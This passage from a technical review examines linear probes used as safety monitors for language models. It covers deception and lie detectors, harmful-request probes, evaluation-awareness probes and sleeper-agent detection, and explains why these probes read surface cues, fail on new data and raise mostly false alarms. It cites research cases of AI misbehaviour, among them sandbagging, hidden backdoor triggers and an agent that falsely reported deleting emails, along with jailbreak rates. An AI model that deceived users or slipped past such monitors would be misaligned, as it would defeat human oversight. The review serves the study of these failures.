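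One of the four Mamba runs on parity had the opposite result. After 23 directions were removed, new probes were at chance, but the network still solved the task. It may have used a nonlinear form of the label, which this procedure doesn't remove.

Removing a direction can also have little effect because the activations hardly vary along it. If a researcher trains the probe on standardised entries, converting its weights back to the original scale divides each by its entry's standard deviation, which gives more weight to entries that barely change. In Mamba-130M on parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and removing it reduced performance by 0.02%. Removing about 255 of the layer's 768 directions reduced performance by 89%, compared with 1% for random ones, although the label remained partly readable. Before interpreting a small effect,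 researchers should check how much the activations vary along the direction and refit the probe.

### The most readable layer and the most influential layer

A layer's encoding of a label can affect the network's output only if later layers use that encoding and enough of them remain to do so. A probe tests only whether the label can be read from the layer, so its accuracy can peak at a layer after the network's answer is already determined.

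*Refit the Probe* compared the two kinds of peak in pretrained models fine-tuned on the bracket task, removing one direction at a time. Layers count from 0, and losses are again shares of accuracy above chance:

| Model | Layer with best probe | Loss from removal there | Layer with largest loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 12 layers | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M, 24 layers | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
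| Mamba-130M, 24 layers | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

The largest losses varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs, so the exact layers for the Pythia models are uncertain. The contrast in Mamba is much clearer. These losses measure how much removing one direction disrupts later layers, which isn't the same as how much those layers depend on the label.

In BERT, too, probe accuracy and the effect of removing a property peaked at different layers. Elazar and colleagues found that when the words to be predicted were masked, removing part-of-speech information harmed the model's predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, while probes read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers.

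Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, found a similar gap when they added directions for emotions to models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the probe did best at the last of 28 layers. Adding a direction for joy there raised the average probability of joy in the model's text by 0.02, the same increase as from a random direction. Adding it at four earlier layers at once raised the probability by 0.55.

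The paper describes this as a 26-fold difference, but that figure compares one layer with four. Layer 18 alone gave 0.15, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. A probe peak at the last layer is an extreme case, since no later layer can respond to the change. In one of the other two models, the best probe layer came before the best steering layer, so choosing a layer slightly before the probe's peak won't work for every model.

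Probe scores often differ little between layers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, AUROC on one dataset stayed within 0.01 of its maximum from three eighths of the depth onwards in the LLaMA and Qwen models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that interventions on Chameleon-7B had their largest effect at layer 5. A probe along the same direction was perfectly accurate there, but it was informative at every layer from 0 to 15, so probing alone couldn't have shown that interventions would work best at layer 5.

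Even at the right layer, a probe's direction can mix information the network uses with information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and by their effect on the model, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only by probe weight changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

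### A direction that predicts and changes behaviour

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, combined a depth profile with two interventions on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. The study used 100 prompts that mildly conflict with the values models usually learn, such as a request to draft a message with an unkind premise. The model asked a clarifying question in 42 cases and complied in most of the other 58. At every fourth layer, a probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would ask a clarifying question.

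Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. It then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layers 36 to 76, peaking at 0.866. As a control, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that had not written any of the answers. That probe reached 0.72, presumably because vague prompts invite questions and any competent model represents that vagueness.

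Both models compute their activations from the prompt, so the gap of about 15 points means only that a probe can read the relevant differences more easily in the large model. Part of the gap may arise because the large model represents the prompts in more detail, whether or not that detail affects its answers.

The interventions are better evidence of influence. Jalal-Kamali took the difference between class means at layer 40 from half the prompts and added it while the model answered the other half. The typical activation there has a length of 12.1:

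| Strength added | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The strongest change was a large disturbance, about as long as the activation itself. But the answers stayed fluent, and the rate moved in opposite directions for positive and negative strengths, which general damage to the model wouldn't explain. Jalal-Kamali ran random-direction controls for removal but not for addition.

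To test removal, the study deleted the layer-40 direction at all 80 layers, so that later layers couldn't restore it. Clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 out of 50. With the two halves of the data swapped, they fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 clarifying questions in the two runs, although it changed the wording of most answers. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result doesn't depend on one particular split of the data.

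The behaviour therefore depends substantially on this direction. Without a refitted probe, one can't tell whether the remaining questions came from other copies of the same information or from a different cause. The experiment also doesn't show that the behaviour is located at layer 40, because the study removed this direction everywhere and didn't compare it with directions from other layers.

### Restoring one layer at a time

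Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, intervened on whole layers instead of directions. They studied FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that saves computation by skipping some of layers 17 to 32 for some tokens. It gave harmful answers to 41.7% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 8.3% for the original model. To find out which skipped layers mattered, Li and Harris restored one at a time while the model processed the prompt:

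| Layer restored | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| 18 | 21.9% |
| 20 | 21.9% |
| 23 | 46.9% |
| 32 | 50.0% |

Each restoration added back one layer, but the effects ranged from no change to a fall of 28 percentage points. Timing also mattered, since restoring layer 18 only while the model wrote its answer left the rate at 50.0%. All these rates are multiples of 1/32, so the sample may be as small as 32 prompts, and the difference between 46.9% and 50.0% could be a single answer. The difference between 21.9% and 50.0% is much harder to attribute to chance.

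A probe for harmful requests already had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16. Restoring a later layer can't change the prompt's activations at layer 16, so this probe would give each prompt the same score in every row of the table. Its score therefore can't explain why the rate of harmful answers more than halved in some rows. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, a probe at layer 20 classified the prompt as harmful, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

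However, changing a single later layer rarely reversed a refusal. When Li and Harris skipped one layer that the model normally executed, six refusals became harmful answers and 170 stayed refusals. Some layers clearly contribute to turning recognition into refusal, but most refusals don't depend on any one of them. The experiment also used a model that already skips layers, so layer 18 may not be equally important in the original Llama.

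Li and Harris also tried replacement on one pair of prompts. They took the layer-16 activation at the last token of a request to teach attackers to exploit login flaws and inserted it into a run on a request to teach developers to repair them. The output began with a refusal to provide tutorials but then outlined the repairs. Inserting a random vector of the same length had no such effect. This suggests that the activation can trigger refusal without changing how the model represents the task, though one pair of prompts is weak evidence.

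### When a monitor needs only a reliable signal

One can reply that a monitor only has to detect a state, whether or not the network uses the signal. Barez and colleagues accept this for detection. Their example is work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden behaviour. Simple linear probes detected the triggered state with an AUROC above 0.99, which didn't require showing that the model used the probe's direction.

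The reply holds if new cases resemble the test cases, the network stays the same and the label is the thing the user wants to detect. The 62 prompts in Li and Harris's experiment show why the last condition matters. They count as successes for a monitor that blocks harmful requests, because the monitor could have stopped the model before it answered. But recognising the request isn't enough for a monitor meant to predict harmful answers, since the model refuses many requests that it also recognises as harmful.

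A probe's signal may not carry over to new cases. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe on Gemma-3-4b-it had 99.6% accuracy on harmful prompts like those in its training data but 29.5% and 34.2% on two other sets of harmful prompts. Intervening on the network's activations for the original prompts wouldn't necessarily have revealed this weakness, so evidence that the network uses what a probe reads can't replace tests on new data.

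Further training can also break the monitor. If the network doesn't use the direction the monitor reads, training can change that direction without affecting behaviour. A direction that the network needs for the behaviour is probably safer to monitor, but training might still make the network rely on another copy of the same information.

The reply fails completely if someone uses the probe to change the network. If a developer deletes the probe's direction from the network to remove deception, the original probe will give every input the same score. It can then no longer distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones, whether or not the deception has stopped. The developer can train a new probe to check whether the label is still readable, but only testing the model's behaviour can show whether the deletion removed the deception.

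## Is a safety probe reading the property or a cue that accompanies it?

Safety researchers rarely find labelled examples ready-made. They can seldom verify that a model lied of its own accord, so they usually tell it to lie and compare those answers with ones it gave when told to be honest. They take harmful requests from collections written to test refusals, and harmless ones from general instruction datasets. They use benchmarks as examples of tests and chat logs as examples of ordinary use. The two classes then differ in wording, topic, length or layout as well as in the labelled property, and a probe can use any of these differences. Part-of-speech labels are less prone to this problem because nouns and verbs occur in the same sentences.

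Control tasks and shuffled labels can't detect when a safety probe is reading a cue that accompanies the property rather than the property, because the cue also predicts the label on new cases from the same dataset.

### Deception on instruction

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested deception probes on four Gemma 3 chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the main dataset, each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt asking for honest answers and once with a system prompt asking for deliberately false ones. A linear probe at each layer read the activation at the last token of the answer.

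AUROC exceeded 0.98 within the first 15–20% of the layers in all four models. Beyond 30% of the depth it stayed above 0.996, with no decline in the final layers. The curve is so flat that the location of its peak is very uncertain. When Kumar resampled the data, the 95% interval for the 27B model's best layer ran from 14.5% to 98.4% of the depth.

Near-perfect detection this early is suspicious. A model has to recall the relevant fact and compare it with what it wrote before it can represent an answer as false, which probably takes many layers. It may need only one attention step, copying information from a few words, to represent that the system prompt asked for false answers. Early success doesn't prove that a probe uses such a cue, since early layers can represent some properties (a single slur can make a text toxic), but it is a reason to check. Kumar therefore excluded the first 30%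 of the layers when choosing the best one.

Excluding early layers changes which layer the study reports, but it doesn't remove the cue. Information about the instruction stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it, and attention can copy it to the last token again at any depth. The exclusion would help only if the cue faded in later layers and the probe read the property there instead.

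In Kumar's results, 29–41% of the "deceptive" cases, depending on the model, contained a correct answer despite the instruction to lie. At the layers chosen after the exclusion, the probe detected these failed lies about as well as the successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 respectively in the 4B model, and 0.998 and 1.000 in the 27B model. The probe evidently doesn't detect whether the answer is false. It may detect an intention to deceive, but the wording of the system prompt would explain the scores just as well.

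Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier doesn't rule out the most obvious cue, the system prompt. The classifier used only word frequencies and performed near chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55 for the two smaller models and slightly below 0.5 for the larger ones. That result favours the probe, but the classifier apparently saw only the answers, because the system prompts would have let it separate the classes perfectly. The probe's input activation depends on the system prompt too.

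Kumar did rule out another cue, the model's uncertainty about the next token. This uncertainty's correlation with the probe's score was never stronger than 0.454, and removing the uncertainty from the activations lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

The study also claims to reject the hypothesis that deception lies along a single direction, because the first principal component alone gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. This doesn't follow, because principal components are computed without the labels. The ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and its AUROC was at least 0.998. The probes' failure to transfer to other kinds of deception is better evidence against a universal direction.

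Adding a style instruction to both system prompts, such as to answer like a pirate, lowered the mean AUROC over eight styles to 0.759 in the 4B model and 0.485 in the 27B model. Kumar then trained probes on four of the styles as well, and they averaged 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four. The study attributes the collapse to narrow training data, but much of the 27B model's recovery came from a change of layer:

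| Probe on the 27B model | Mean AUROC on the four styles not used in training |
|---|---|
| Layer 27, trained without styles | 0.485 |
| Layer 34, trained without styles | 0.921 |
| Layer 34, trained with four styles | 0.983 |

Training on varied styles therefore added about 0.06 but did not remove the original confound, because the styled answers still came from contrasting system prompts.

### Keeping the system prompt fixed

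A more direct test puts true and false answers after the same system prompt. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer questions both as the default assistant and as one of 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther. In these data, the system prompt perfectly predicts whether an answer is true. They then placed both answers after the persona's prompt and tested the probes again. These are AUROC values for four of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

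| Probe's training data | Different system prompts | Same system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false answers to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| True and false statements, some after an order to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The probe in the third row could never use the system prompt as a cue, and its score hardly changed. The first row shows again that avoiding early layers isn't enough. The usual selection rule would have placed the first row's probe at layer 4 of 80. Von Klinski and colleagues moved it to layer 22, which did best on separate role-play data, but its score still fell below chance.

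However, the drops can't all be attributed to the system prompt. After the flat-earther's prompt, a true answer is also unlikely and contrary to the instructions, and a probe might respond to either of these properties.

### Harmful requests and their phrasing

The probes in *False Sense of Security* did very well on familiar datasets but missed most harmful requests from new ones. To find out what the probes had learned, the study used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content with something innocent while preserving the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should not flag these rewritten requests, but these probes flagged 63–92% of them, depending on the model and dataset.

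GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their instructional phrasing. The table gives accuracy for requests derived from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions:

| Model | Original test set | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

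According to the study, the probes were responding to two cues, instructional phrasing and trigger words. The test for trigger words used harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, and the probes flagged 40–80% of them.

The second column is strong evidence that the probes respond to something other than harm. The recovery in the last column is weaker evidence because the experiment paraphrased only harmless requests. A probe that classifies all unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would show the same recovery, and these probes do miss most harmful requests from new datasets. Paraphrasing the harmful requests too would have distinguished the two explanations.

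Choosing another layer made little difference. Probes just after the first layer were 94–98% accurate on data similar to their training data, but they detected only 23–33% of requests in AdvBench, which was not used in training. Probes at middle layers detected 32–46%, and those at last layers 34–43%. When asked directly, the same three models correctly classified 98.5–99.8% of the requests in AdvBench and another harmful dataset, except that Qwen scored 96.5% on the second. The models could therefore recognise the harm, but the probes could fit their training data without relying on that ability.

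### Does the model recognise a test?

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results may not predict its behaviour in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* probed six models for this recognition. Its probe direction is the difference in activations between two paired prompts, averaged over 16 pairs. The prompts in each pair match in topic, style and length, but one mentions a real user and the other an AI evaluator.

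The AUROC above 0.7 mentioned earlier is the best layer's score at separating chat logs from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The study argues that surface features are unlikely to dominate the direction because the training pairs are matched, but it acknowledges that the test prompts differ in topic, style and length. Matching the training pairs doesn't remove those differences. If the word "evaluator" shifts activations towards those typical of formal writing, for instance, the direction could separate a benchmark from casual chat even if the model doesn't represent the benchmark as a test.

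Some of the depth profiles are hard to reconcile with a stable representation of being tested. In Nemotron3-49B, AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance afterwards. In the Olmo models, AUROC fell below chance at several layers, meaning the direction ranked the two sets of prompts in the wrong order.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) paired six phrasings that present a task as an evaluation with six that present it as ordinary use, keeping the task text identical across all 36 pairs. For each pair, Noël computed the difference in mean activations between the two phrasings and scored it by the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer.

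The wording determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested. Across four Qwen2.5 models, three wording combinations with the same evaluation phrasing gave correlations with model size of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. With only four models, the sign often changes by chance, but the trends reappeared when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the test prompts. Directions from different combinations had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for directions from the same combination but different tasks. The choice of model explained only 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

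The prompts used to build the direction share identical task text, so they don't differ in topic, but the prompts used to score it can. Noël scored it on 400 prompts from an existing test set, and a classifier that saw only their words separated tests from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.993. The words "choice" and "would" were typical of tests, while "write" and "message" were typical of ordinary requests.

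The two studies also got different results when they tested meaningless directions. The random vectors in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* performed at chance. Noël took another group's matched pairs, randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as positive, and recomputed the direction. The resulting directions reached 70–116% of the published scores.

Part of the conflict comes from the scoring. Even if a random vector's AUROC averages 0.5, its largest distance from 0.5 over all layers is almost always above zero. Noël's scale measures this distance, so an AUROC of 0.7 scores 0.20. The swapped pairs averaged 0.203 or 0.220 for Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the prompt format. Those averages don't apply as floors to other models and test sets, or to a score that keeps its sign, but they show why a best-layer AUROC of 0.7 needs to be compared with a floor computed with the same pairs,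 layers and scoring rule.

### Varying the cue and the label independently

A crossed design includes every combination of label and cue. Suppose the first entry of an activation averages 3 for benchmark layout and −3 for chat layout, and the second averages 1 for a test and −1 for ordinary use. Each entry has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

If all tests in the training data have benchmark layout and all ordinary requests have chat layout, the best linear probe computes 3 × first entry + second entry. A test in chat layout then scores 3 × (−3) + 1 = −8 on average, so the probe almost always calls it ordinary use. If all four combinations are equally common, layout no longer predicts the label, and the best probe reads only the second entry:

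| Case | Accuracy, trained on matching layouts only | Accuracy, trained on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark layout | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| Ordinary use, chat layout | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| Test, chat layout | 0.6% | 84.1% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark layout | 0.6% | 84.1% |

On the usual test set, which contains only the first two cases, the worse probe looks better. HSIC has the same problem. With 0/1 labels, linear HSIC is 2.5 on the confounded data and 0.25 on the crossed data, so nine tenths of the first value comes from layout.

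Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, carried out such an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Benchmark questions and the first messages of chat logs served as the usual two classes, with their lengths matched. For the missing combinations, an AI model rewrote chat messages as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning dataset stood in for tests in conversational form. The table shows how many prompts the layer-24 probe classified as tests:

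| Training data | Test, benchmark layout | Test, casual | Ordinary use, casual | Ordinary use, benchmark layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual two classes | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four combinations | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Averaging the differences separates the effect of purpose from that of layout. For the usual probe, changing ordinary use to a test raises the share by 4.3 points in benchmark layout and 0 in casual form, an average of about 2. Changing casual form to benchmark layout raises it by 98.8 points for tests and 94.5 for ordinary use, an average of about 97. For the probe trained on all four combinations, the averages are about 96 points for purpose and 3 for layout. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone without a benchmark layout had almost no effect on the usual probe. Its error was also about the same at every reported layer from 8 to 31, so excluding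 layers wouldn't have helped here either.

The better probe may still not recognise tests. All its examples of ordinary use came from the same chat logs, so it could have learned to distinguish those logs from the other datasets by topic. It classified none of the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, as tests. A crossed design separates the property only from the cues that the researcher thought to vary, and each additional binary cue doubles the number of combinations.

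### Matched pairs and classifiers that see only text

Matched pairs are a simpler remedy, but the wording that creates the label can itself be a cue. Abdelwahab and colleagues had GPT-4o write one text with a concept such as ambition and one without it, both from the same sentence template. At the embedding layer, accuracy on the last token was close to 50%, but that token's embedding can't reveal differences in vocabulary elsewhere in the text. The average of all word embeddings, which can reflect those differences, gave 87% accuracy.

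A classifier trained on the text alone can reveal cues that accompany the property. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tried four such classifiers for unsafe prompts, one each using single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of 3 to 5 characters, and length alone. The study trained and tested them on the same splits as the probe and used the best one, which was the character classifier, as its baseline.

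A high score from a text-only classifier shows that the dataset contains an easy cue, but not that the probe uses it. In *False Sense of Security*, a classifier based on short word sequences usually exceeded 95% accuracy, close to the probes' scores. Scores this high and this similar mainly show that the dataset is too easy to distinguish a good probe from a bad one. The evidence that the probes use the cue comes from the tests on rewritten requests.

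The probe in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reads the internal state of a safety classifier to find unsafe items that the classifier missed. It caught between 29.1% and 80.6% of them across six combinations of safety classifier and dataset. A text classifier caught between 6.6% and 55.8%, and was at least 21.6 percentage points worse in every combination. The simple surface features that the text classifier used therefore can't account for the probe's performance.

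The text classifier must also receive all the text the model has read. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision to intervene were only slightly better than a text classifier before the model reasoned, but much better afterwards. The classifier received only the prompt, so the later gap may come from words in the reasoning.

### Subtracting what the surface explains

Subtracting the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's does not necessarily isolate evidence of the property. Braun (2026) tested this method in *Excess Separability* on benchmark contamination, where the label is whether a text occurred in the model's training data. The baseline text classifier combined average word embeddings, character sequences, simple counts such as length, and the probabilities that an unrelated model assigns to the text.

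In simulations without any contamination, a test based on this difference should have raised a false alarm about 5% of the time. It did so in 3% of runs with 96 baseline features and in 98.8% with 1,200. The larger baseline had more weights to learn from the same number of texts, so baseline accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0%, and the test flagged the wider gap as contamination. Adding useless features to a safety probe's baseline could therefore make the probe look better.

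Comparing layers removes this error, because a baseline accuracy that is the same at every layer cancels out of any difference between layers. But surface cues can become easier or harder to read with depth. In simulations where their readability grew by half from the first layer to the last, a test for a rising profile gave false alarms 71.7% of the time.

Braun estimated a baseline for each layer by taking reference texts that the model should not have seen in training and splitting them by a surface feature. On real Pythia models, this baseline varied by up to 29.1 percentage points across layers. A probe's results can therefore differ widely between layers even when the labelled property is absent.

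The corrected score was very noisy. Repeating the split changed the correction by 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as shuffling the labels changed the score. After Braun took this into account, the only significant result went from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745, so the method was inconclusive. The method also can't make up for badly chosen comparison texts. Without contamination, someone who saw only the texts should be unable to tell the two groups apart. Most existing benchmarks have no comparison set that meets this condition.

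### What does "deceptive" mean?

Removing every cue still leaves the question of what the label marks. "Deceptive" can refer to an instruction, a false statement or an intention, and these often disagree:

| Case | Instruction to lie | False statement | Intention to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lies as instructed | yes | yes | debatable |
| The model is told to lie but answers correctly | yes | no | debatable |
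| The model is told to be honest but makes a mistake | no | yes | no |
| The model misleads the user with selected truths | no | no | yes |

Kumar's main dataset labels each example by the instruction the model received. To check whether an answer was false, Kumar searched it for the exact text of the correct answer. When asked in which war *South Pacific* is set, one model named World War II, and the check counted this as a successful lie because the stored answer was "WWII".

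A truth probe can also respond to whether an answer follows instructions rather than whether it is true. In one experiment, von Klinski and colleagues asked a model to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. On a set of such questions, all but one of the existing probes had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39 on Llama 3.3 70B, so they usually rated the wrong answer in the requested brackets as more truthful. The exception reached 0.956, but it had ranked false answers above true ones in the original persona test.

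Their own probe scored 1.000, which is unsurprising because it was trained partly on instructions to answer falsely, so its training data also separated truth from obedience. Other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, an existing probe scored almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt.

von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently answers when it has no incentive to lie. A model playing a flat-earther therefore lies, even though it is openly following its role. They chose this definition because users see the same false content either way. It suits a monitor for known falsehoods, but not one meant to find models that secretly pursue their own goals.

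*Telling FIBS* (2026) labels 163,016 transcripts by whether they contain knowing falsehoods. Many end with a question, such as whether the model answered accurately, followed by "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is honest if the earlier answer was accurate and false if it wasn't, and the reverse holds for "No". If all four combinations are equally common, a probe can't predict the label from the earlier answer's accuracy or the final word alone. But the labeller still has to know that the model recognised whether its earlier answer was accurate, or a mistake would count as a lie.

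Suitable examples of strategic deception, the kind that worries safety researchers most, are scarce. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds seem insufficient on their own. Kumar tried to collect examples of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Kumar kept a question only if the model answered it correctly when asked to be honest and incorrectly when asked to underperform. Of up to 2,000 questions per model, at most one qualified.

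## How well do safety probes work on new cases and at low false-alarm rates?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 deception probes are the usual reference point for how well a probe can work outside its training data. As described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe is trained on simple factual statements presented as the model's own words. Each statement appears once after a system prompt to pretend to be honest and once after a prompt to pretend to be deceptive, and the probe is trained to distinguish the two. The method excludes the last five tokens of each response so that the probe can't simply detect whether the statement is true. On much more realistic cases, such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging, the AUROC exceeded 0.96.

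This was a striking result for such simple training data, but the probe sometimes flagged completely honest answers, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play. Its performance also depends on the model and test cases. When Natarajan and colleagues used the same default prompts on Gemma 2 9B, the probe's AUROC for detecting sandbagging was 0.518, barely above chance.

A probe with a very high AUROC can still be a poor monitor. A monitor that checks large amounts of ordinary traffic has to work at false positive rates below 1%, but AUROC is the detection rate averaged over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. The range below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to that average, so a probe could detect nothing there and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

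### High AUROC, few detections

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on AI agents doing everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. The agents faced pressures such as a notice that claimed authority or a file that wouldn't open. An AI judge compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done. In one case, a Gemini model used up its query quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

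The researchers fed transcripts from Gemini agents to a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations at layer 27. The highest score of any token counted as the score for the whole run. The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. A combination of three probes, which also covered concealment and evasive wording, had 0.943. These are the shares of deceptive runs they caught:

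| False positive rate per neutral turn | False claims | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The first column of results includes only 37 deceptive runs, so 18.9% is seven runs, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 10% to 34%. The probes also used GLM's activations while it processed text that Gemini had written, so they measured how another model represents a misleading report. A probe on the agent's own activations might do better or worse.

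### How many alarms would be false?

If deception is rare, most alarms are false even at a low false positive rate. Let π be the share of cases that are deceptive, d the share of those that the probe catches, and f the false positive rate. Then

share of alarms that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

As an illustration, suppose that one run in a thousand is deceptive, and that the rates for false claims in the table above apply to whole runs. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are deceptive:

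| False positive rate | Deceptive runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 999 | 98.1% |
| 2% | 57 | 1,998 | 97.2% |
| 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 98.0% |

For half the alarms to be correct at the first row's detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.019%, or one false alarm per 5,300 honest runs.

AgentDecept's rates are actually per turn, and its runs average 16 turns. If false alarms at different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, of honest runs. The AUROC of 0.979 suggests a much lower figure, assuming it compares whole runs, as the case counts imply. At the 1% threshold, 81.1% of deceptive runs go unflagged, and each scores below every flagged honest run. If a share f of honest runs is flagged, these pairs alone reduce the AUROC by 0.811f. The AUROC is only 0.021 below a perfect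 score, so f is at most 2.6%. False alarms probably cluster in a few runs, but up to about 2,600 honest runs could still be flagged alongside the 19 correct alarms.

### Transfer to other kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different pairs of honest and deceptive system prompts, sets of facts, token selections and layers. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the token selection 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, prompts explained 71.0% and layers 5.8%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. On Gemma they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, so the small share for layers doesn't show that early layers would have worked as well.

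Their tests on ten deception datasets suggest that deception is several things. The default probe's AUROC ranged from 0.984, on lies that the model had explicit instructions to tell, to 0.374 on a dataset where models face pressure to contradict facts they know. A prompt pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the latter to 0.697. The averages over all ten datasets were:

| Choice of prompts | Mean AUROC |
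|---|---|
| Default pair | 0.689 |
| One pair for all datasets, chosen on separate cases | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each dataset, chosen on the test cases | 0.797 |

The last figure is too optimistic, because the researchers used the same cases to choose the best probe and to score it. But some of the advantage is real. When they chose the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. They also wrote test cases for 16 types of deception, such as bluffs, evasions and forgeries. The probe meant for a given type beat the default for 12 of the 16 types but was among the top three for only eight. So knowing the type of deception in advance helps, but it doesn't guarantee a good probe.

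Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent to deceive, since the prompts matter much more than the facts. But changing a prompt also changes its incidental wording, and Noël found that such changes can reverse the results of probes for test recognition. A universal probe may not be easier to find in larger models, since Kumar found that representations of different types of deception overlapped less as models grew.

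A probe can fail on a new task even when the model's activations contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play deception, using activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.874 on one insider-trading dataset, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the new tasks reached 0.936 and 0.950 on the insider-trading datasets and 0.869 on sandbagging, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. Those scores could partly reflect cues peculiar to each dataset, but they show that a linear probe could separate the classes well at this layer.

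Yoo and Skapars tested whether a better direction could be learned from role-play data by searching the 100 directions for those that transferred best. Using 8 to 15 of them, a probe trained only on role-play reached 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.832 on sandbagging. The search used labelled cases from the new task, which a developer facing an unknown kind of deception wouldn't have. The directions that the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activation.

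They then had an AI judge read the texts at both ends of each direction and rate how general the contrast seemed. The 19 top-rated directions raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading dataset, without using any of its labels, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

### The best layer depends on the dataset

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared probes at 20% and 66% of the depth of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. These are the AUROCs of the logistic-regression probe on four kinds of lie:

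| What the model does | 20% of depth | 66% of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a false claim about itself, as instructed | 0.76 | 0.84 |
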